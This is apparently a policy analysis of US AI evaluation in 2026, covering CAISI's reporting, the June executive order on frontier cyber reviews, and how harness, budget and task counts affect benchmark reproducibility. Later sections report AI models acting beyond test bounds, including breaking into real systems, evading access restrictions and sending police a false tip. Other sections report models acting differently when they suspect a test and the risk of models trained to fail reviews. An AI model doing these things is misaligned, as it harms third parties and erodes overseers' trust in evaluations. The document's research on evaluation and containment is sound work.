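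CAISI also gave models less computing power than UK AISI did. It allowed about a million tokens on the hacking benchmark, while UK AISI allowed up to 50 million on its hardest challenges. The two institutes count tokens somewhat differently and use different challenges, but the gap is so large that CAISI's scores may be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

An outsider with enough hardware could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and repeat the test on seven of the nine benchmarks. PortBench is private, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the abstract reasoning tasks from the public. CAISI has a good reason to include private tasks, since a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But DeepSeek cannot itself run two of the tests on which its model did badly.

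Even CAISI's own figures for the same model can differ. Its July report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, gave an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. The institutes did not explain the difference, but a change in the harness could account for it. CAISI also found that leaving out a prompt recommended by GLM-5.2's developer lowered scores on its mathematics benchmarks by 5–10%. A difference of this size would matter only for a model close to a threshold, where it could decide the outcome.

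### The reported halt to publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. The Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

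The White House did not confirm or deny the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers and companies build on it.

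The centre resumed publishing within three weeks. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the model's weights. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three models are Chinese. The GLM-5.2 report also gave scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, but only for comparison.

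CAISI may have stopped reporting on censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan told it to study whether the models repeat those talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish what it found. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered censorship in September 2025. In a letter of 13 August 2026, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published such findings. He gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until 1 September to explain this, the reported block on assessments and the removal of documents about the testing agreements.

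The Associated Press went further in November, reporting that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, given the July assessments. The centre has also continued to publish guidance on how to test models. In October the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark made through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The AP also reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

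If officials gave the instruction the Journal described, it stopped applying to Chinese models within six weeks but may still apply to American ones. NIST's list includes no separate evaluation of an American model after the o1 test of December 2024, although CAISI has had agreements to test such models ever since. That gap began eighteen months before the reported instruction, so the instruction can't be the only reason for it.

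## What makes an evaluation reproducible

CAISI and UK AISI both published their token limits, which are very different, so readers can see one reason the two institutes' scores might differ. A second team trying to reproduce a score also needs to know every other condition that could change the result, and roughly how much the score would vary if all the conditions stayed the same.

### What testers must record

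Official guidance on these questions is recent. NIST's January 2026 draft covers three stages: choosing goals and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, added advice for outside evaluators. The network consists of nine countries, including the United States and Britain, and the European Union. Both documents are voluntary.

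The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also keep full logs of what the model received and produced. The advice is mainly about simpler tests, such as sets of questions, and leaves most of the detail on agents (models that use tools over many steps) to other documents. Hacking tests are nearly all of that second kind, so their records need to be longer:

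| Condition | What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, who served it and how | Some providers run a model with less memory for text or at lower numerical precision |
| Safeguards | Which refusals and filters were on, and any attempt to get around them | A refusal looks like a failure, even if the model could do the task |
| Harness | Code version, prompts and handling of long histories | A harness that mishandles a long reply can turn a success into a failure |
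| Tools | Every tool, and what the model could reach over a network | A model with internet access may look up the answer |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and the reasoning setting | A model often solves more tasks with a larger budget |
| Attempts | The number of attempts at each task | More attempts give more chances of at least one success |
| Scoring rule | How testers combine attempts, and who or what grades them | The same attempts can produce different scores |
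| Task set | Its version and size, and which tasks testers used for practice | Practising on the scored tasks inflates the result |

The scoring rule alone can change a result by ten points. OpenAI's o1 scored that much higher on hacking challenges when it needed to succeed only once in ten attempts than when it had a single attempt. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the lower one when defenders would catch the attacker after the first failure. If a language model does the grading, its instructions are also part of the scoring rule. US AISI (2024) printed its automated grader's prompt in a report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so another team could at least use the same wording.

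The model version is probably the hardest condition to preserve. A developer may keep changing a model until its release and then withdraw the version that the government tested. For others to check the result later, the agency would have to ask the developer to keep that version running. Even then, the answers would not be identical. A model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters its choice of words, but the International Network warns that outputs vary even when testers set it to zero, partly because providers process requests in batches.

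Testers also have to decide whether to give every model the same prompts. The International Network holds that the scoring should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A review that looks for dangerous hacking skills has that aim, and identical prompts could lead testers to clear a dangerous model because the prompts worked badly with it. The agency could instead standardise the effort by giving its staff the same number of days and the same practice tasks for each model, and having them log every change they make.

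### How far the harness moves a score

Most recent measurements of how the harness affects scores come from programming tests, but a harness does the same job in a hacking test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. If a score of 50% triggered a review, the model would have faced one only when tested in Claude Code.

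Setting a token limit doesn't make an evaluation reproducible either, because harnesses use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test of command-line tasks in which the same model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

Many of these gaps come from single runs, though, and scores also vary between runs with the same setup. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment with 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks. But another model's score rose by 13 points when it was rerun in the same harness with the same settings.

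Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used such reruns as a baseline for judging the effect of switching harness. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on software repair tasks, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of about 450 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were smaller than five points.

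The exceptions matter more for a government test. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with the model Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode does not continue replies that hit the output length limit, and the deficit was associated with those replies. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the hard tasks. An agency therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and correct every other model's score by the same amount.

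*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the choice of model moved scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. This is reassuring for ranking models. But a review with a threshold compares one model with a fixed score, and the harnesses in that analysis still differed by almost nine points, so the choice of harness could determine which side of the threshold a model falls on.

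Agreement between harnesses also varies by subject. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different harnesses agree on which models are best, with 1 meaning full agreement. The figure was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15, with a wide margin of error, on one about using websites. The paper recommends testing each model in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. No comparable figure is public for a government's classified hacking benchmark.

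Running more tests in the same harness will not remove the harness's effect on the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that average out, such as those from task selection and reruns, from the effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method. A harness is also a fixed choice. The usual error bar covers only the errors that average out, so testers can try several harnesses and report the spread.

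### How many tasks, and how many runs

Chance enters that part in two ways. The testers might have picked easier or harder tasks, and the model might have done better or worse on another attempt at the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first data variance and the second prediction variance. A standard formula, which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied to programming tests, combines them:

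variance of the mean score = (B + W / k) / n

n is the number of tasks and k is the number of attempts at each. B is the between-task variance, which is large when the model finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. W is the within-task variance, which is large when the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same task. The square root of the result is the standard error.

A model that scores 60% might have B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. (For pass-or-fail tasks, the two must add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.) With forty tasks run once each, the variance of the score is 0.24 / 40 = 0.006. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. The true success rate on tasks of this kind will lie within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time.

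| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.7 points | 45–75% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.6 points | 47–73% |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 3.9 points | 52–68% |

Suppose a review applies to any model with a true success rate of at least 65%. With forty tasks, the testers can't tell whether this model meets that threshold, even if they run each task five times. A model with a true rate of 60% would score 65% or more about three times in ten on forty freshly chosen tasks, and about one time in nine on 160.

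The testers would need to run about 370 tasks once each to put 65% outside the range around a score of 60%, and CAISI's hacking benchmark has only 285. Even 370 tasks would often be too few, because a model with a true rate of 60% will score above 60% about half the time, and the range would then include 65% again. Liu and Han reached similar numbers when they compared harnesses. They found that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and that detecting a difference of five points four times in five takes 445 tasks.

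The table also shows that 160 different tasks give a much more precise estimate than 200 runs of forty tasks. Rerunning tasks shrinks only the W part of the formula, so the standard error would still be 6.3 points if the testers ran each of the forty tasks a million times.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little variation to average out. For the typical model, unlimited reruns would have narrowed the error range by at most 14%.

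Results may well differ on hacking tests, since those were short programming problems run at a low temperature. Claude Mythos Preview had mixed results on the same simulated company network, and reruns are more informative when results vary that much. But they measure only how often the model defeats that one network. In the formula, n is then 1, and if networks varied as much as the tasks in the example, the between-task part alone would give a standard error of 40 points for simulated networks in general.

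Testers can also overstate their precision by counting reruns of the same task as separate evidence. If they run the forty tasks ten times each and treat the results as 400 separate pieces of evidence, they will calculate a standard error of 2.4 points and a range of 55.2% to 64.8%, which seems to rule out 65%. The correct standard error is 6.5 points, because the model has still faced only forty tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that, with five runs, this mistake makes the range about half as wide as it should be. After correcting it, they could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

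Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that several runs should be required. Two models with the same average may fail very differently, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. In a hacking test, the unpredictable model may be more dangerous than its average suggests, because an attacker can try again. Two or three runs of each task are enough to tell roughly which kind a model is.

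### Which error to report

Everything above assumes that the testers want to know how a model would do on hacking tasks in general, but they might care only about a particular set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduced a February 2026 report, calls the first quantity "generalized accuracy" and the second "benchmark accuracy". An evaluator needs to state which one a score refers to, because their errors differ.

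In the worked example, an agency could define its threshold as 65% on these exact forty tasks. The choice of tasks would then no longer be a source of error, and five runs of each task would give a standard error of √(0.08 / 200), or 2.0 points. A score of 60% would be clearly below the threshold. The agency would have a decision it could defend and repeat, but it would have learned less about the model's hacking ability than the small standard error suggests. CAISI's standard error of 0.9 points for a model on ExploitBench, which has only 41 tasks, probably also leaves out the error from the choice of tasks.

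How closely a second laboratory's score should match the first's depends on whether it uses the same tasks. If it runs the same forty tasks five times each, the two scores should be within about 5.5 points of each other 19 times out of 20. A bigger gap suggests that some condition changed. If the second laboratory writes forty new tasks of the same kind, the scores could differ by up to 18 points even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

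NIST recommends a family of statistical models that estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like the method CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These statistical models can give a narrower error range from the same data, but they need more assumptions. They can also expose faulty questions, such as one that every strong AI model fails but weak ones pass. NIST tried them on results from 22 AI models and three public benchmarks, none of them about hacking.

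No formula helps much if the tasks are too similar. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compares sets of 100 mathematics problems. The score varied by 2.65 points from one set to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.24 points when the 100 problems were variants of only ten templates. The same could happen with hacking tasks. All 41 tasks in ExploitBench concern one piece of browser software, so a model that knows that software well may score far above its general ability.

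Elicitation also uses up tasks. The International Network advises testers to refine their prompts on one group of tasks and calculate the final score from another group, which they have not looked at. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, which is eight to twelve out of forty. With ten tasks, each run once, the standard error in the example would be 15.5 points. The guidance says that the size of each group matters more than the percentages, but an agency with only forty good tasks would have to choose between eliciting a model's full ability and measuring it precisely, so it would be better off writing more tasks.

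### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6

Developers publish some of these conditions with their own results. OpenAI wrote in the notes to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it tested every model on ExploitBench with the benchmark's API harness and five seeds. A seed is the starting value for a computer's random choices, so this amounts to five runs. OpenAI also reported using "reasoning continuity", which presumably means that a model kept its reasoning from one step to the next.

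The announcement gives enough detail for another team to start reproducing the test. But it does not give the harness version, a token limit or the exact version of each model, and it does not state whether safeguards were on during the test. It refers readers to a separate system card for further safety evaluations.

A second hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, has time limits of two and six hours. OpenAI ran it through an internal connection that produces text faster than the one its customers use, and every attempt that counted stayed within the limits. When the company converted the times to the expected speed of the public connection, some exceeded the limits.

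An outside team could therefore use the same model, tasks, harness and time limits and still get a lower score, because some attempts that succeeded at OpenAI would run out of time. Without the note, that team might have suspected the company of exaggerating. This is a reason for agencies to limit tokens or steps as well as hours, since neither depends on connection speed. A time limit may still be useful if an agency wants to know how quickly an attacker could act.

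### Secret tasks and secret methods

If an agency published everything in the table above, including the tasks, others could easily repeat its test, but developers could also easily distort the results. A developer could train a model on the answers, either deliberately or by collecting them with other text from the internet, and the score would then partly measure memory. A developer that wanted to avoid a review might instead train the model to fail those tasks. Some hacking tasks also contain working attack methods that the government has good reason to keep from criminals.

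Those reasons justify hiding the tasks but not the method (the harness, budget, number of runs, scoring rule and error calculation). A developer gains little unfair advantage from knowing that a model gets five attempts and 50 million tokens.

 The cost of a hidden method is that nobody outside can find its mistakes.

Such mistakes are common even in well-known public tests. The Princeton researchers found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, graded some tasks against wrong answers, which made models look overconfident when they had solved the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions that one of the benchmark's official harnesses showed models example data that overlapped with the test. Outsiders could find both problems because they could read the tasks and the code. A classified test may have similar faults, and a developer whose model scores just above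 the threshold would have no way to look for them.

Evaluators can keep the tasks secret and the method open by using a sealed task set. NIST began a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers have never seen and scores them all the same way. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so the programme doesn't yet cover hacking.

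A sealed set of test tasks stays sealed only if the developer can't collect the tasks during the test. When testers reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer could record every task. The agency would need the developer to agree not to keep those records, or would have to run the model on its own machines, which would require the developer to trust the government with the weights.

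Along with the harness, the agency could publish a few sample tasks written in the same way as the secret ones. Developers could then check that the harness works with their model and that the scoring is sensible. If a model did much better on the samples than on the secret tasks, the agency would have reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the samples. The agency could also release old tasks as samples after replacing them, which would let outsiders check past decisions, though only after a delay.

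Neither measure shows that the agency ran the secret part correctly. To check this, a second laboratory with security clearance could repeat the test on the same sealed tasks and publish only whether the two scores agreed within the stated error. In the worked example, a gap of more than 5.5 points would need an explanation.

When outsiders review confidential material, they can disclose the conditions they worked under so that readers can judge how independent the review was. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed part of an internal Anthropic report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They stated that they had relied on that report alone and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but that it had redacted nothing and their conclusions had not changed during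 its checks. However, they did not repeat any tests, so their review is weaker evidence than a second laboratory could provide.

### Tests that models recognise

Even a fully documented test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was under evaluation, and Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally towards greater compliance with safety expectations, as Upstox reported. Anthropic did not think this had hidden any important problems. In a hacking test, though, a more compliant model might hold back, and the testers could mistake that for a lack of skill.

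The International Network advises testers to report any remarks showing that a model suspects it is being tested. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript without such remarks doesn't rule out that the model recognised the test.

Mistaking real systems for simulated ones has already caused harm. In evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such break-ins. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of records. Anthropic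 noticed the omission only while preparing transcripts for METR, which is a good argument for outside checks.

### Keeping a test contained

UK AISI had a similar problem without any misconfiguration. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, internet access during a capture-the-flag challenge, as was its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

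Ordinary evaluations can reach real websites too. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for two months.

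Anthropic then cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had already built a filter that blocks a model's action, ends the task, and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online. The filter makes the test safer, but it adds another condition to record, because a false alarm would count as a failed attempt unless the testers exclude it.

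Blocking internet access can make a score more trustworthy. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. But a real attacker can download tools and read manuals online, so a model without internet access may look weaker than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by putting copies of common tools and manuals inside the test environment.

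Evaluators who block network access also have to check that the harness still works. OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time a model uses them, and the download fails without a connection, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. A second team that blocked the network but didn't install the program would have tested the same model with broken search tools.

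## How the June 2026 order was drafted and what it says

Trump signed the June order less than seventeen months after revoking Biden's reporting requirement. In between, he cut funding and staff at CISA. The administration changed its mind mainly because of one AI model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because it feared that a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws would help hackers attack critical infrastructure. It gave access to the US government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions. Much of the internet depends on these companies' software, and early access let them look for flaws and repair them before attackers had a comparable model.

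By May the White House was helping to decide who could use Mythos Preview, without any published rules. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this an "ad hoc licensing process" and cited press reports that officials had stopped Anthropic from adding companies to Glasswing. Officials paid less attention to OpenAI, which was running a less restrictive access programme for GPT-5.5, even though tests by OpenAI and the British institute had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos Preview. Another developer could not have worked out from these two cases what level of capability, or how many customers, would lead officials to step in.

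Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had alarmed people inside and outside the government, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview, which may help explain why the Treasury got a leading role in an order about cybersecurity.

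### The drafting, from late April to 20 May

White House officials described some of their ideas to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April. The New York Times reported on the plans on 4 May, citing US officials and people briefed on the talks. According to Bloomberg Government's summary, *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), Trump might create an AI working group, and one proposal included a government review of new models.

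The president's advisers disagreed in public about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews tests of a drug before anyone can sell it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The administration used the same phrase in its fact sheet on the signed order.

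The Commerce Department wanted its own centre, CAISI, to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. Kahn took this account from a Washington Post story, so it is second-hand, but the order's final wording fits it well.

On Tuesday 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which repeated a report in The Information based on unnamed people. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) cites four anonymous sources who said that industry officials began receiving details that night. Most companies therefore had less than two days to react before the planned signing, though three of them had heard some of the plans weeks earlier.

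The anonymous accounts either got an important detail wrong or described an earlier draft. Axios reported on 20 May that developers would share their models at least 90 days before public release. The draft that leaked two days later said they would share them at most 90 days before release to trusted partners.

### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Gold and Holmes reported for CNN, citing an unnamed source, that the White House had already postponed the order several times.

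Trump explained the decision to reporters that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Most other details about the decision come from unnamed sources.

According to those people, the main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March. One official said Sacks called the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Politico reported that he raised his concerns on Wednesday night, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Politico also gave a less political explanation, that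 leading chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

Sacks reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review would slow their releases and help China catch up. He also feared that a voluntary review would come to work like a licence, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it.

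The draft already contained a clause against mandatory licensing, which answered part of Sacks's objection. But the clause could not bind a later president or stop officials from informally pressuring companies, as they seem to have done over Glasswing. His worry about compulsion was therefore reasonable, though cancelling the order would not have removed that pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly argue that without an order the government would still get access to models, through back channels and on terms that could change from case to case.

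The industry was divided over the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary testing, and only two weeks before Musk's reported call, xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models. A more practical complaint was the length of the review. Companies had wanted no more than 14 days, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors*.

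Trump was also under pressure from the other direction. Days before the planned ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives sent him a letter organised by a group called Humans First. Gizmodo reported that they urged him to sign the order. They also went further than the order, calling on the government to test powerful models and approve them before release. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published the day after the cancellation, found that 79% supported government testing before release and 87% supported a power to block dangerous models. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, but even a slanted question would probably not explain majorities that large.

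The episode also exposed a weakness in the usual drafting procedure, which is meant to collect agencies' objections before a draft reaches the president. Agencies had spent weeks negotiating the text, but when it was ready to sign, Sacks, who no longer held a White House post, took his objections straight to Trump.

On 22 May Axios (2026) published the draft from before the cancellation, and Gizmodo printed a full copy from its own source. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, this time without a ceremony. Two unnamed White House officials told Politico that he had signed it in private.

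### The draft and the signed text

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost identical to the leaked draft. Apart from changes such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", it differs in two places.

| Clause | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2: cyber defence, clearinghouse, grants and hiring | Deadlines of 30 or 60 days | Same |
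| Section 3, opening: who represents the Commerce Department | The director of NIST | The Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Section 3(a): how to measure hacking ability | A classified benchmarking process | Same |
| Section 3(a): who makes the determination | The director of the NSA | Same |
| Section 3(b)(ii): government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
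| Section 3(b)(iii): choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Section 3(c): mandatory licensing or preclearance | Not authorised | Same |
| Section 4: prosecutions | A priority for the Attorney General | Same |
| Section 5: rights enforceable in court | None | Same |

The change to the review period was a clear concession to the industry. Politico called it "the AI industry's latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), and the new 30-day period is much closer to the 14 days that companies wanted than to the original 90. But the leaked draft shows that the ban on mandatory licensing was already in the text Trump refused to sign, so he did not add it to win over Sacks or anyone else.

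A shorter review also makes the government's workload easier to manage. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered, the agencies would have had about six models to test at any one time with 90-day reviews, compared with about two with 30-day reviews.

However, this gives testers less time to find problems. UK AISI's work with OpenAI on GPT-5's safeguards, for example, took far longer than 30 days. Measuring a model's hacking ability usually takes less time than repairing its safeguards, so a month may be enough to decide whether a model passes a threshold. But it leaves little time to rerun the tests if the test harness is faulty.

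Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) pointed out the other change, which gave the Commerce Secretary a formal place in the process. The draft had named only the director of NIST, who works under the Secretary. After the dispute over who should lead, this looks like a small gesture to Commerce. The department still has no vote and is only one of the offices that the lead agencies must consult.

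### What section 3 provides

Section 3 makes the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) jointly responsible for developing the classified benchmarking process and designing the voluntary framework. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to do both. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST).

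Section 3(a) sets out the benchmark and the threshold for a "covered frontier model", then gives the decision to one official: "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. Neither Commerce nor the Treasury is on this shorter list, although the Treasury is one of the three departments in charge of the whole section.

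The order does not make entirely clear what the NSA's director determines. Read strictly, "such a determination" means setting the threshold. Washington Technology understood it to mean deciding which models meet the threshold, which would be the natural job for whoever controls the benchmark. But the clause that lets a developer ask for a ruling on a particular model says only that the developer would "engage the Federal Government". The order does not settle which office would give the ruling, and a developer that disagreed with the ruling would need to know.

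Whether a model is covered depends only on its advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason, and neither would a very large model that was poor at hacking. The order contains no score, list of skills or example of a model that would qualify. The public therefore cannot see the threshold that determines whether Mythos Preview is a covered frontier model.

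The other two parts of the framework, early access for the government and the joint choice of trusted partners, are optional for the developer of a covered model.

Section 3(b)(ii) allows the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner. Outside organisations such as hospitals, banks or software companies would get access next, and the public last.

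If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 November, government access could begin on 1 September, 75 days before the public release. With only one day between the two releases, government access could begin 31 days before the public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage, so customers can't tell from the 30-day limit how long they might wait. A developer that planned to skip the partner stage would have no obvious date to count back from.

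Section 3 does not require the developer to wait for the government's results. The clause limits how long the government has early access but does not provide for a verdict at the end. A company could give the agencies a model for ten days, hear nothing and release it on schedule.

The order left many details for the framework to fill in, and it does not settle who runs the tests. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that developers might run it themselves. Their staff would then probably need security clearances, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised companies to start thinking about obtaining them.

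The order also doesn't say what qualifies a company as a trusted partner or how to settle disagreements about who should be one. This matters outside the AI industry because a bank or power company with early access can search its own systems for flaws before attackers have the same model, while a competitor without early access has to wait.

A developer would also want to know whether a new version of a covered model needs a new review. This matters because the later version of Mythos Preview did better in the British institute's tests than the earlier one. Axios reported that, before the cancelled signing, an industry source asked whether giving the US government a model would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The order does not mention allies, so it is unclear whether the British institute would have to wait for access as a trusted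 partner.

The order calls for "appropriate" protection of a developer's secrets while the government has its model, including measures against insiders who might steal or leak it. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about how they had built, trained and tested their models.

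Agencies finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it, according to The Next Web.

### Why the NSA, and why not

The main reason to give the decision to the NSA is that it knows more about real attacks than any civilian office. A score on a hacking benchmark means little unless someone can compare it with what criminals and foreign governments can already do, and much of that information is classified. Kahn noted that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to such information, or know advanced hacking methods as well as parts of the national security establishment do. A tester without that knowledge might warn about a technique that foreign spies have used for years, or miss one that would be new to them.

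Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order overall and thought the threat justified its drawbacks. But they warned that a classified NSA benchmark, combined with a government role in choosing trusted partners, would let officials favour some companies over others. Companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks.

A developer also has little chance of showing that the NSA has made a mistake. CAISI has published the benchmarks, budgets and error margins behind several of its evaluations, so outsiders can look for faults in them. The NSA's process is classified, so outsiders cannot check it, and the developer sees the assessment only if the agencies consider it appropriate. The developer might never learn that its model crossed the threshold because of a badly written task.

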